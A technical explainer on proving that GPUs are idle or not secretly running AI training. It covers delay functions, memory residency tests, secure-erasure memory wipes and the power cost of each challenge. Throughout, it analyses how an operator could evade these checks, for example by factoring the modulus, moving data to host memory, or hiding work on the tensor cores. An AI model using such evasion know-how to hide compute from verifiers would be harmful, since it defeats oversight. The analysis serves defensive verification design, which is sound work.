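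Several parties can jointly generate such an N without any of them learning its factors, but *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) notes that this has proved challenging and error-prone. Doing the squarings in class groups, a different number system, avoids the need for secret factors but relies on assumptions that cryptographers have studied less.

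An operator could also try to factor N. Verifiers would probably use the same N for many challenges, so factoring it once would break every later challenge that uses it. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reported that Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number, in September 2026 using about 4,900 GPU-days. An operator with 1,000 similar GPUs could do that in about five days. Lu used a known algorithm whose running time rises steeply with the size of the number, so the result doesn't threaten 2,048-bit numbers.

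Giving each data centre its own N would limit the damage from one factorisation, but attackers can share work between numbers of the same size. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes a method from Google DeepMind's AI agents that factors each additional 1,024-bit number with about 30 times less computation than earlier shared methods. Numbers of 2,048 bits remain out of reach, so a verifier would want at least that size. Boneh and colleagues point out that a sufficiently large quantum computer would factor these too.

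### Filling a GPU with chains

A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of operations at once, but the squarings in a chain must run one after another. Several threads can share the arithmetic within each squaring. If 32 threads do so on a T4, one chain occupies about an eightieth of the chip's 2,560 CUDA cores. Another job could use the rest of the chip and barely delay the answer.

Monfared and colleagues therefore run many chains at once, each with its own starting number. A batch of 256 chains with 2^20 steps each takes about 268 million squarings. This total is fixed, whereas the work in a hash puzzle is random, so the limit on spare capacity applies to a single answer and not only to an average over many. The chip's top speed is now the number of squarings it can do per second when running as many chains as it can hold.

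The verifier therefore measures the throughput of the whole batch, which is parallel work. The sequential steps within each chain still limit how much extra hardware can help. Suppose a chip can run 128 chains at full speed and the verifier sends 512. The batch takes four times as long as one chain. Four such chips could finish in a quarter of the time, but forty would be no faster than four, because the steps within each chain must still run in order. However, a processor that squares faster would finish every chain sooner, and an operator could still send the whole batch to another machine.

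Pausing is also easier to notice. An operator can suspend a batch and resume it later, since the current values of 256 chains take up only 64 KB. But if an idle chip always needs about 30 seconds, a 20-second pause means the answer arrives after about 50 seconds. In a hash puzzle, a verifier could mistake the same delay for bad luck.

### The delay tests on a T4

Monfared and colleagues timed batches of 256 chains on a T4 with no competing job, 100 times at each of several values of T. The times varied far less than those of the hash puzzle and grew almost in proportion to T, as expected from a fixed number of identical steps. These results also show that start-up costs were small and the chip's speed was steady during the tests. A verifier could therefore time a short batch to predict how long a longer one would take on the same chip, though these runs don't show how the times would change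 over weeks of heat and heavy use.

Monfared and colleagues then varied the number of chains, M, to see when the GPU was full. If a batch of M chains takes t(M) seconds, its throughput is M / t(M), and they define utilization as

Util(M) = [M / t(M)] / [highest throughput observed].

For example, if 64 chains take 10 seconds and 256 take 20, the throughputs are 6.4 and 12.8 chains per second. If 12.8 is the highest observed, 64 chains count as 50% utilization. In the tests, utilization rose quickly with the number of chains, then levelled off. After that, adding chains lengthened the run almost proportionally.

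A verifier has to send enough chains to reach this plateau, because below it the chip has CUDA cores free for other work. However, 100% on this scale is only the best throughput this program achieved. A better program might exceed that, and the scale doesn't measure the tensor cores.

For the contention test, Monfared and colleagues ran chains of 2^20 steps alone and alongside TinyLlama, Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama-2 model. They found that the chains ran more slowly when a model was using the same chip, and concluded that the test is highly sensitive to competition for the CUDA cores. Their discussion gives no percentages, so a verifier can't use it to predict how much slowdown a given model would cause.

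The number of chains in this test is also unclear. The text gives 256, but the chart's caption gives 128. If 128 chains don't fill a T4, a model could use some of the idle cores without delaying the chains, and the test would understate how sensitive a full batch is.

### Work on the tensor cores

The squarings run on the CUDA cores, so a delay function, like a hash puzzle, hardly uses the tensor cores. The tensor cores provide about 94% of the A100's arithmetic capacity, based on the peak speeds that Kimpson and colleagues quote and counting 16-bit and 32-bit operations equally.

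A job on the tensor cores would still interfere with the chains somewhat, because both kinds of core share the circuits that issue instructions and hold working data. But the chains hardly compete for memory bandwidth, because their current values fit in a few dozen kilobytes. The hash puzzle based on Argon2id does compete for bandwidth, so a delay function may be even worse than that puzzle at revealing a job that relies mainly on the tensor cores and HBM.

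It's unclear from the T4 results how serious this is. Monfared and colleagues note that some of the models' programs relied mainly on tensor cores and others on CUDA cores, depending on the software. A program that multiplies matrices on the CUDA cores would slow the chains a lot, but that is little evidence of how much a training run on the tensor cores would slow them. A clearer test would run the chains alongside a program that only multiplies matrices on the tensor cores, preferably on a chip that developers use for large training runs, such as the H100.

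A verifier would have to send a matrix puzzle and the chains at the same time to cover both kinds of core, because alternating them would always leave one kind free.

### Can anyone speed up the squarings?

Nobody has proved that the squarings have to be done one at a time. Rivest and colleagues wrote in 1996 that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise them to any large degree, although a small amount of parallelism is possible within each squaring. Years later, in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated two separate efforts that had just solved a time-lock puzzle he had helped to set up. Both had done the squarings on faster hardware, without finding a shortcut.

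Boneh and colleagues also cite a partial proof from 2020 by Lior Rotem and Gil Segev, who showed that speeding up repeated squaring is equivalent to factoring N for any "generic" algorithm. A generic algorithm uses only operations such as addition and multiplication and doesn't use the digits of the numbers. The proof doesn't rule out a faster method that uses the digits.

Such a method defeated MinRoot, another delay function. Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari (2022) proposed it in *MinRoot* for the Ethereum blockchain, which needed a slow function so that participants couldn't manipulate its random numbers. Each round of MinRoot takes a fifth root modulo a prime of about 256 bits. The usual method of computing this root needs about 254 squarings in a row. The designers claimed that even 2^128 processors couldn't make the function more than twice as fast.

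In April 2023 the Ethereum Foundation invited researchers to spend three days attacking it. Their attack used the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. The attacker computes the roots of many small primes in advance. Given a number x, a huge number of processors each multiply it by a different number whose root the attacker already knows. Eventually one of the results has only small prime factors. If it were 12, for example, its root would be the root of 2, times the root of 2, times the root of 3, which the attacker has stored. Dividing this result's root by the root of the number that x was multiplied by gives the root of x.

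In *Analysis of MinRoot*, Leurent, Mennink and colleagues (2023) calculated that about 540 million processors could compute MinRoot 20 times as fast if messages between them took no time. Biryukov and colleagues later described a version of this method that computes MinRoot 3.7 times as fast with about 34 million processors, and showed that two related functions, VeeDo and Sloth++, have the same weakness.

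It isn't clear that anyone could build such a machine. A chip designed for MinRoot completes a round in 230 nanoseconds. Light travels only 70 metres in that time, so the processors would have to sit very close together and would be extremely hard to cool. The attack still disproved the assumption behind the design, and the Ethereum Foundation paused its plans.

The trick applies in principle to squaring modulo N, because the result for a product is the product of the results for its factors. But a 2,048-bit number is far less likely than a 256-bit one to split into small primes, and most of the work in the best factoring methods is also finding numbers that split this way. An operator who could make the trick work at that size would probably be close to factoring N.

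Even a successful attack of this kind wouldn't help an operator who has to answer on a full GPU. The attack finishes one chain sooner by doing far more work in total, but an operator hiding a training run needs to do less. The operator could reduce the work by learning the factors or by using a more efficient squaring program. Monfared and colleagues wrote their program with CGBN, NVIDIA's general-purpose library for large numbers, and one written for this specific task might be faster.

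## How does a memory-bound challenge show what a GPU is holding?

A delay function's working values fit in a few dozen kilobytes, so it reveals almost nothing about what fills the rest of a GPU's memory. A memory-bound challenge reveals more, because the answer comes late if the operator has moved the challenge's stored data out of the GPU to make room for a model.

Memory-bound challenges began as another defence against junk mail. *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that a puzzle that takes a few seconds on a new PC could take several minutes on a handheld computer. Memory speed varied much less, and the time to read one item typically differed by no more than a factor of two among machines built in the previous five years. The paper therefore proposed puzzles that require many reads from unpredictable places in a table too big for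 the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on or near the processor.

Their table held the inverse of a function that is easy to compute forwards, so a sender could also work out an entry without looking it up. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (2003), Dwork, Goldberg and Naor calculated that about four forward computations could replace one lookup, and that this would eventually be quicker as processors got faster. They instead used a table of truly random numbers, which can't be rebuilt from a shorter description. The sender reads a series of entries, each of which helps determine where to look next. Dwork and colleagues proved, for idealised hash functions, that the sender can't avoid a large number of memory reads. In their tests, a 233 MHz set-top box was only about four times slower than a 3.06 GHz workstation.

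A residency test for GPUs also uses random data and unpredictable reads. It works because a GPU reads its own memory much faster than it reads its host's, whereas the spam researchers chose memory-bound challenges because different machines read memory at similar speeds.

### Capacity, bandwidth and latency

Memory can limit a computation through its capacity (how much it holds), its bandwidth (how much data it delivers per second) or its latency (how long one read takes). Memory-hard functions need a lot of capacity but don't necessarily move much data, and *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance* (Ren and Devadas, 2017) gives an example of one that doesn't need much bandwidth. Such a function would make a poor residency test, because it could run almost as fast with its data stored across a slow link.

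GPUs hide latency well because thousands of threads can have requests under way while one waits for data, so bandwidth usually limits their speed. For latency to be the limit instead, each read in a puzzle has to depend on the result of the last. *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)* (Condrey, 2026), a draft standard for showing how digital content was produced, does this and also directs successive reads to the same bank of memory, so that the hardware can't overlap them. Condrey argues that such a puzzle will stay hard to speed up, because latency depends on how far signals travel and how quickly memory cells respond.

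### How Argon2id fills its memory

Monfared and colleagues built their residency test on Argon2id, the memory-hard function they also used for the hash puzzle. It was designed mainly for passwords, and Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, in *RFC 9106*, give the full specification. With 1 MB of memory, a single pass works as follows:

1. The program hashes the inputs, which include a salt and an optional secret key, and expands the result into the first two blocks of 1,024 bytes each.
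2. It computes each later block by mixing the block just before it with another earlier one: B[j] = G(B[j − 1], B[z]).
3. In the first half of the memory, a fixed schedule determines z. In the second half, the first 32 bits of block B[j − 1] determine it.
4. When all 1,024 blocks are full, the program hashes the last one to get the output.

The fixed schedule protects passwords from an attacker who can observe which addresses the program reads. In the second half, each finished block determines which earlier block the program needs next, so the program can't fetch that block early or plan which blocks to discard.

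A program can save memory by discarding blocks and recomputing them when needed. If it keeps every second block, it always has the B[j − 1] needed to rebuild a missing block, but B[z] is missing half the time. Rebuilding B[z] requires another block that is also missing half the time, and so on, so each rebuild takes an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 calls to G. If the program keeps only every fourth block, B[j − 1] is often missing too. Each missing block then requires rebuilding more than one other on average, and the work multiplies until it reaches the start of the memory.

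This simple model assumes that references are spread evenly and that the program doesn't save what it rebuilds. Real attacks are more sophisticated, and for a single pass of Argon2id, Biryukov and colleagues report that the best known attack cuts the product of time and hardware area by a factor of about 2.1.

That protection covers only the 1 MB that each copy of Argon2id uses as working space. The large dataset in the residency test must instead be random, so that the operator can't compress or recompute it.

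### The residency test

Monfared and colleagues ran the test on an H100 with a dataset of 60 GB, three quarters of the chip's 80 GB of HBM. It has five steps:

1. Before testing begins, the verifier has the random dataset loaded into HBM.
2. At a random moment, the verifier sends a batch of nonces, fresh random numbers that prevent precomputation as the salts do in a hash puzzle. The network card can write them straight into the GPU's memory.
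3. The GPU combines the dataset with a mask derived from a nonce. It then runs many copies of Argon2id in parallel, mixing data from the dataset into their blocks.
4. The program joins the outputs, hashes them into one short digest and returns it.
5. The verifier checks the digest and the response time.

The verifier needs its own copy of the data to check the digest, but it can compute the correct digest before it sends the nonces.

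The verifier must either send the full 60 GB dataset, which takes 48 seconds over a 10-gigabit link, or generate it by a method that is slow to repeat. If a fast program expanded the dataset from a short seed, the operator could delete the data and run the program again when a challenge arrived. A program that generates a terabyte per second would rebuild 60 GB in 60 milliseconds.

Monfared and colleagues recorded both the total response time and the computation time the GPU reported, but an outside verifier can rely only on the total, which it measures on its own clock.

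### How late should the answer be?

If the challenge reads S bytes once, and the data arrives at B bytes per second, the reading takes S / B seconds. Moving the dataset from HBM to the host's memory should therefore delay the answer by

ΔT = S / B(link) − S / B(HBM).

Monfared and colleagues use only the first term because the second is so small. An H100's HBM delivers up to about 3,350 GB per second, and its PCIe link up to about 64 GB per second in each direction. At these rates, reading 60 GB takes 18 milliseconds from HBM and 938 milliseconds over PCIe, a difference of 920 milliseconds.

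The measured gap was smaller. Monfared and colleagues took 550 measurements to compare a "hot" dataset in HBM with a "cold" one in the host's memory, which the GPU read directly over PCIe. They report a gap of more than 350 milliseconds and call the two cases trivial to distinguish.

A slow link can't explain why the gap was well under 920 milliseconds, because a slower link would have made the gap larger. One possible explanation is that the challenge didn't read the whole dataset. At 64 GB per second, a delay of 350 milliseconds corresponds to about 22 GB. Monfared and colleagues describe a masking pass over every block of the dataset, but elsewhere they describe each test as a single hash over a fixed region of memory.

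Another possible explanation is that the GPU read and hashed data at the same time. Suppose hashing takes 570 milliseconds when the data is already in HBM. If the GPU can hash one part while the next crosses the link, the cold test takes 938 milliseconds in total, so the gap is only 368 milliseconds. A verifier could tell these explanations apart by repeating the test with datasets of different sizes. If overlap is the cause, a more efficient hashing program would widen the gap.

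The cause matters when an operator moves only part of the dataset to the host's memory. If the challenge reads the whole dataset and the link limits its speed, each gigabyte moved adds about 16 milliseconds. If hashing hides most of the transfer time, the operator could move several gigabytes without a visible delay. The hot and cold tests don't show which is the case, because they put the whole dataset in either the GPU's memory or the host's.

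Monfared and colleagues also tested remote execution and "pre-touching", in which a program accesses the data shortly before the timed run. Pre-touching reduced the response time, but the hot and cold cases remained clearly distinguishable. The traffic went through Google's cloud network, where delays are usually far below 350 milliseconds, so this result is weak evidence of how well the test would work for a verifier on another continent with a less stable connection.

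### Faster links between processor and GPU

NVIDIA's GB200 connects its GPUs to the host processor over NVLink-C2C, which carries up to 450 GB per second in each direction, about seven times as much as the H100's PCIe link. The newer Vera Rubin doubles that speed. The table applies the same formula to the published peak speeds, first for 60 GB and then for a dataset that fills three quarters of one GPU's HBM.

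| System | HBM speed (GB/s) | Link to host (GB/s) | Expected delay, 60 GB | Expected delay, three quarters of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 with PCIe | 3,350 | 64 | 920 ms | 920 ms (60 GB) |
| GB200 | 8,000 | 450 | 126 ms | 294 ms (140 GB) |
| Vera Rubin | 22,000 | 900 | 64 ms | 230 ms (216 GB) |

Larger memories offset part of the loss, but only if the verifier reserves more memory. If the measured gap shrank in proportion to the expected one, reserving 60 GB on a GB200 would give a gap of about 48 milliseconds, which ordinary internet delays could hide.

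Some recent systems still use PCIe, which makes the test easier. Supermicro's *Secure AI* lists 288 GB of HBM for each GPU in an HGX B300 server. Three quarters of that would take 3.4 seconds to cross a 64 GB/s link.

A fast link also helps an operator who leaves the dataset in GPU memory. The operator can keep a model's weights in the host's memory and fetch them as needed. This makes most models very slow over PCIe, but the slowdown is much smaller over NVLink-C2C.

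A latency-bound test might suit these systems better. In such a test, the GPU could follow a chain of a million reads through the dataset, with each read determining the next address. If a tenth of the data is in the host's memory, about 100,000 reads take the longer route. If each of those takes an extra microsecond, the answer is delayed by 100 milliseconds, however much bandwidth the link has. The chain also reads only a tiny part of the dataset, so it would use little of the GPU's capacity. Monfared and colleagues chose a bandwidth-bound design, and their results don't show how well such a chain would work.

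### What can run beside the dataset?

Monfared and colleagues also ran language models of several sizes on the H100 while it held the 60 GB dataset. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, didn't fit in the remaining memory, so part of the dataset spilled into the host's memory. The answers then came visibly later than with the smaller models. They conclude that heavy pressure on HBM is immediately detectable and an operator who keeps the dataset in place has to accept a slower model.

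That holds for a model that needs the reserved space. With 16-bit weights, Qwen2.5-72B takes up about 145 GB, more than the card's entire memory. A model that fits in the remaining 20 GB doesn't displace the dataset. The residency test shows that most of the memory was occupied when the challenge arrived, but the processors could have been working at full speed on something else. A matrix puzzle has the opposite weakness, since it can keep the tensor cores busy while a model stays in memory.

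Twenty gigabytes per chip might still be enough for serious training, because developers already divide large models among many chips. On 1,000 H100s, the unreserved memory adds up to 20 TB. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's records, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 TB, leaving 4 TB for all the intermediate results. Training would be slower than usual because the chips would have to work on smaller batches and exchange data more often.

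The verifier can shrink this space by reserving more memory. A 76 GB dataset would leave 4 GB per H100, or 4 TB across the 1,000 chips, which is too little for that trillion-parameter model. An honest operator couldn't do much with the GPUs either, so this method suits chips that are supposed to be idle.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure extends this to all of a device's memory. The verifier has the operator fill the memory with known data, then asks for pieces of it. If the operator can return any piece on demand, the memory has no room for anything else. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the first software-based version to Perito and Tsudik in 2010. Researchers developed these protocols mainly for small connected devices that might contain malware.

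An operator could cheat by storing the data on another machine and fetching it when asked. Until 2019, software-based protocols assumed that the device was cut off from outside help, for example by jamming its radio or putting it in a metal enclosure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a time limit. The verifier asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and allows too little time for a distant helper to reply.

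In their simplest protocol, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory. To avoid sending so much, another version has the device compute the data from a short seed. Each block gets a label, which is the hash of its own number and the labels of certain earlier blocks:

label(v) = H(v, label(p₁), ..., label(pₖ)).

A cheater could still discard a label and recompute it when asked. Bursuc and colleagues therefore designed the network of dependencies so that this takes a long time. Suppose the device should hold m labels and the cheater stores fewer. However the cheater chooses them, at least as many labels as are missing can be recomputed only by working through a chain of at least γ hashes. If q is the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the time limit, the protocol requires

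q < γ.

When this condition holds, a cheater who stores a fraction f of the required data passes each round with probability about f, and all r rounds with probability about f^r. For example, a cheater who uses 1% of the memory for something else passes all 700 rounds less than one time in 1,000. With a limit of 1 millisecond per round, 700 rounds take at most 0.7 seconds.

The condition also solves the seed problem in the residency test. The verifier can send a short seed instead of 60 GB if rebuilding a missing piece takes longer than the time limit.

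### Wiping the memory of a GPU server

samdorey (2026), in *Memory Wipes*, a post from the engineering company Amodo Design, applied this protocol to a server with H200 GPUs. On the server's CPU, the chosen hash function ran at 40.9 million hashes per second. With a time limit of 1 millisecond, q is therefore 40,900. The construction needs γ to be a power of two, so samdorey used 65,536 for the server's main memory and 32,768 for the GPU.

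Computing the labels is the slow part. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion 32-byte labels, but most labels in the network are too easy to recompute and serve only as intermediate steps. With a single large network, the program must compute 9.1 trillion labels, over 2,000 for each one it keeps. At the CPU's measured rate, that takes about 61 hours. An earlier version of the post gave shorter times because it did not account for discarding the easy labels.

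samdorey then divided the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller network. A small network needs fewer intermediate labels, and the processor can fill many chunks at once. Scaled up from the H200 measurements to the memory of a GB200 compute tray, the estimated time falls to 43 minutes, not counting disks.

The margin in q < γ is fairly thin. A cheater could recompute 65,536 hashes in 1.6 milliseconds at the measured rate, so a program or chip that hashed 60% faster would break the condition. Doubling γ to 131,072 would widen the margin and add only about 13% to the work, because the number of intermediate labels per stored label grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the network's size.

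Disks are much slower. samdorey tested a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GiB, the speed fell to between 70 and 180 MiB per second, and filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, filling the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take over 24 hours if the drives were filled one after another. Writing to several at once could shorten this considerably.

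The test has to cover the disks too, because an operator could otherwise copy a hidden model to a disk, let the verifier wipe the GPU, and load the model again afterwards. The same applies to any other machine the operator can reach. A time limit of 1 millisecond doesn't exclude a server in the next rack, which can reply within microseconds. All the connected memory therefore has to be full at the same time, including the memory in network switches. samdorey has no method yet for filling the switches. A small part of the memory can't be wiped, because the machine needs its operating system and drivers to run the test. The target is to keep this part below 1 GiB.

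A wipe also interrupts all other work, and it shows only what the machine held at that moment. samdorey proposes combining wipes with network taps, which record the traffic entering and leaving the machines. An operator trying to continue a secret training run after a wipe would have to bring the model back through a monitored connection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes network taps the default source of evidence and lists "memory pinging" as an optional addition.

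### Keeping the memory full between wipes

Researchers have also sketched a memory-exhaustion protocol, which would keep a GPU's memory full for as long as the verifier wants to be sure that the GPU is idle. The verifier fills nearly all of the memory with random data and then sends challenges back to back. Each challenge could ask for a dot product, in which the GPU multiplies every stored number by a fresh random one and adds up the results. Reading 80 GB of HBM takes an H100 about 24 milliseconds, so the verifier could send about 40 challenges a second. An operator who had deleted much of the data couldn't answer in time. Keeping the data and answering the challenges would leave little memory or time for other work.

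However, a GPU can easily share a dot product with its host. Suppose the host's processor can read its own memory at 335 GB per second, a tenth of the HBM's speed. The host could then store about a tenth of the data, compute that part of the sum and send the GPU a single number, which would free about 8 GB of HBM without delaying the answer. A matrix multiplication would be a better challenge, because a host processor is much further behind a GPU in arithmetic than in reading memory. It is an open question whether this would be enough on an H100, and the basic sketch doesn't cover groups of connected GPUs.

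The protocol's more ambitious version would restrict a GPU to one approved job, such as running a particular language model. The job's data would fill the memory in scrambled form, and the GPU would update it with an obfuscated program, whose code reveals nothing useful about how it works. The operator then couldn't unscramble the data to make room for another job. Known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for a language model, and the security argument is still informal and lacks a good definition of success. A strict definition would forbid the operator from learning anything except the job's final output, which would rule out even a harmless look at the model's intermediate results.

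## What does each challenge cost in power, memory and throughput?

Filling a GPU's memory leaves little room for other work. This is intended if the chip should be idle, but it is a drawback if the chip has a permitted job to do. Monfared and colleagues measured how the four challenges affect a GPU that is already running a job. In each ten-minute run, a language model worked continuously on the GPU, alone or alongside one of the challenges. They recorded average power draw, average memory use and how many tokens (words or parts of words) the model processed per second. They did this for five models, from TinyLlama to Qwen2.5-72B.

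They present the results as bar charts and describe them in words, without percentages:

| Challenge | When it runs | Extra power | Extra memory | Slowdown of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Continuously | Considerable | Considerable | Noticeable |
| Matrix puzzle | Continuously | Considerable | Considerable | Noticeable |
| Delay function | Continuously | Considerable | Considerable | Noticeable |
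| Residency test | At random moments | Negligible | Very large | Negligible |

The charts' scales end at about 360 W and 94 GB, which suggests that the card was not the common version of the H100. NVIDIA lists that version at 80 GB and up to 700 W, and the H100 NVL at 94 GB and 350–400 W. Another chart in the paper gives the card's memory as 96 GB. The 60 GB dataset takes up 64% of the memory on a 94 GB card and leaves 34 GB for a model. On an 80 GB card, it would take up 75% and leave only 20 GB.

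The continuous challenges need memory for different reasons. At the size used in the other H100 tests, the matrix puzzle's two input matrices and their product use about 8.6 GB. Ten thousand copies of Argon2id, at 1 MB each, use 10 GB. The delay function's chains use only kilobytes, so nearly all of its memory must go to the program and its buffers, and better programming could probably reduce that amount.

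### Why the residency test uses so little power

The residency test leaves the GPU alone between challenges, while the other three keep it busy all the time. The random gaps in the experiment averaged 60 seconds. If one probe takes half a second, probes occupy

0.5 / (60 + 0.5) ≈ 0.8%

of the time, or about five seconds in a ten-minute run. Even if the model stopped completely during every probe, it would lose less than 1% of its output. If each probe raised the power draw by 300 W, the average would rise by only 2.5 W.

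The low power draw and small slowdown therefore come from the schedule. A matrix puzzle that ran for half a second once a minute would draw about as little power and cause about as little slowdown. The residency test's advantage over such a puzzle is that its dataset has to be in memory whenever a probe arrives, so it also constrains the operator between probes. For the same reason, it takes up memory between probes.

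### Electricity for chips that should be idle

Holding the dataset takes extra power even on an otherwise unused chip. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured an H100 at 71.8 W with no program using it. Opening a GPU program raised this to 121.7 W before the program did any work, because the chip's clock jumped from 345 to 1,980 MHz and stayed there. Filling up to 64 GB of memory then changed the power draw by less than half a watt. This small change is expected because the memory has to refresh every row regularly, whether or not the row holds data.

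The residency test needs a program to stay open to keep the dataset in GPU memory, which constantly adds about 50 W to the power draw of an otherwise unused H100, based on measurements from a single card. In 18 days of records from 14 H100s, Vadari found a difference of about 71 W between cards with and without an open program. Monfared and colleagues couldn't measure this extra power in their comparison because their baseline already had a program open for a language model.

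The table works this out for 10,000 H100s over a year (8,760 hours), using Vadari's measurements for the idle states and NVIDIA's 700 W maximum for an active chip.

| What each GPU does all year | Average power per GPU | Energy for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no program open | 72 W | 6.3 GWh |
| Holds the dataset | 122 W | 10.7 GWh |
| Holds the dataset and answers a half-second probe about once a minute | 126 W | 11.1 GWh |
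| Answers continuous challenges | Up to 700 W | Up to 61.3 GWh |

Continuous challenges use up to 55 GWh a year more than leaving the chips idle, and the residency test uses 4.8 GWh more. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs up to $5.5 million a year for continuous challenges and $480,000 for the residency test, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. The 55 GWh figure is most realistic for the matrix puzzle. The delay function may draw well under 700 W, as Monfared and colleagues describe its power use as moderate. At 7 MW, the whole fleet would draw a sixteenth of Basu's estimate for the Pearl network.

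The memory-exhaustion protocol would also use power continuously, because its challenges follow one another without a break. Switching the chips off would save even the first 6.3 GWh, if the verifier could confirm that they stayed off.

Newer chips draw more power. Wccftech lists a maximum of 1,200 W for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and 1,400 W for Blackwell Ultra. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports 2,300 W for Rubin. At that power, continuous challenges on 10,000 Rubin GPUs could use about 201 GWh a year. But these chips compute much faster, so an agreement covering a fixed amount of computing capacity would involve fewer of them.

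Some of the extra 50 W may be avoidable. Vadari writes that NVIDIA's software offers no low-clock state for a chip with an open program, but Fraunhofer IIS's *Rethinking the Energy Bill of Large Language Model Inference* describes locking the clock at a lower speed with a single command. A verifier who allowed this would need to know the clock speed during each probe. Otherwise an operator could secretly raise the clock, answer on time, and have capacity to spare.

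### Lost output on chips with a permitted job

A continuous challenge increases a working chip's electricity use and reduces its output. Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, found that a GPU's cores are idle most of the time while a language model generates text, and that the chip never reaches its power limit. Lowering the clock during text generation saved up to 32% of the energy and reduced throughput by less than 1%. A compute challenge could use those idle cores, which would increase electricity use but need not slow the model much.

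Other chips have little power to spare. Vultr's *GPU Power and Thermal Monitoring* shows four AMD GPUs averaging 640–680 W each while running a large language model, with a limit of 750 W per GPU. A challenge on such a chip could add only about 70–110 W, so it would mostly take capacity away from the model.

Monfared and colleagues report a noticeable slowdown from every continuous challenge. This may be because separate programs on a GPU often run one at a time, so one can delay another even when they need different parts of the chip. A delay function should interfere with text generation less than the hash puzzle does, because text generation depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

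The contention tests give a rough estimate of how much capacity a challenge takes from a model. The matrix puzzle took about 2.1 times as long alongside Qwen2.5-72B as it did alone. By the formula for spare capacity, the puzzle used about 48% of the chip's capacity, leaving at most 52% for the model. An operator whose model could otherwise have used the whole chip would need nearly twice as many GPUs to produce the same output. The puzzle took only 1.3 times as long alongside TinyLlama, so TinyLlama used at most 25% of the chip. A model that small may not have needed more, in which case it lost little throughput.

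Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* calls a 5% slowdown potentially too costly for a training run that lasts hundreds of days. Half-second probes take 0.8% of each chip's time, which seems well below that level, but their timing can multiply the lost training time.

Suppose 1,000 GPUs train one model in five-second steps, and all must finish a step before any can start the next. If each GPU is probed independently at random times, about once a minute, around 80 probes arrive during each step. If each probe pauses training on its GPU for about half a second, nearly every step finishes about half a second late because the other GPUs must wait, and the run slows by about 10%. Probing all 1,000 GPUs at the same moment would reduce the slowdown to about 0.8%.

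Challenges could also run in the gaps that training leaves. Oracle describes filler work that runs beside a training job to smooth out sudden drops in power and stops within milliseconds when the job needs the GPU. A challenge could replace this filler and use energy that the operator would have used anyway. Its answer times would then reflect how much GPU capacity the other jobs left free, but the verifier would still need to know how much the permitted job should have used.

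### The cost of withheld memory

How much keeping the dataset in HBM slows a model depends on whether the model fits in the remaining memory. The negligible slowdown in the ten-minute runs is therefore compatible with Monfared and colleagues' warning that it makes a model significantly slower.

The Qwen2.5-72B model run on the H100 had its weights compressed to 4 bits and took up about 48 GB, a third of what the 16-bit version needs. Even so, the model and the 60 GB dataset together exceeded the card's memory. If part of the dataset spilled into the host's memory during the ten-minute runs, as it did in the contention test, the model kept its speed only because the operator was failing the challenge.

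To pass, an operator would instead have to move part of the model off the GPU. On an 80 GB H100, 28 GB of the 48 GB model would no longer fit. Generating each token requires all of this model's weights, and reading 28 GB over a 64 GB/s link takes about 0.44 seconds, while reading the whole model from HBM takes about 0.014 seconds. Each user would therefore get roughly two tokens per second at best, compared with up to 70 on the same card without the dataset.

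Splitting a model across several cards avoids the slow link but uses more chips. In a paper on sharing GPUs between applications, Liu, Qiao and colleagues put the memory use of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B at about 65 GB. The model fits on one 80 GB card, but needs four if 60 GB is reserved on each.

Smaller models fit, but they can still lose throughput. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-oss-20B and similar models need 10–13 GB. The memory left after loading the weights holds a cache of the text in each conversation. OpenMetal, a cloud provider, explains that the space for this cache limits how many conversations a card can handle at once and how long they can be. A 13 GB model on an 80 GB card normally leaves 67 GB for the cache. With the dataset in place, it leaves 7 GB, so the card can serve only about a tenth as many conversations of the same length. A single user might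 not notice, but a busy service could need many more cards.

Reserving memory for the residency test interferes least with jobs that do a lot of arithmetic on little data, such as running a small model for a few users or training one that fits easily in 20 GB. A hidden job of the same kind would fit just as easily, so the test is also least able to detect hidden work in these cases. On a chip that should be idle, the reserved memory has no other permitted use, so the operator pays only for the electricity.

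The same 60 GB takes up a much smaller share of memory on newer cards. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB, so the dataset would use 21% of it and leave 228 GB. That is enough for three copies of GPT-oss-120B, so unfortunately a hidden copy would fit alongside the dataset.

### Sampling less often, or with easier puzzles

Monfared and colleagues point out that a verifier can save energy by sending challenges less often or making them easier. If an H100 that should be idle spends a tenth of its time on compute challenges and keeps a program open for the rest, its average power falls from 700 W to about 180 W. But the answers then account for only a tenth of its time, and the verifier has to wait longer to collect enough of them to detect a change.

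Easier puzzles save energy only if the GPU spends less total time solving them. Suppose a GPU must solve six puzzles a minute and each takes ten seconds at full speed, so it is always busy. If the verifier halves the difficulty but still asks for six a minute, the puzzles take only half the GPU's capacity, and the other half is free for a job the verifier can't see. If the verifier asks for twelve of these easier puzzles a minute, it gets answers more often, but the GPU uses as much energy as before.

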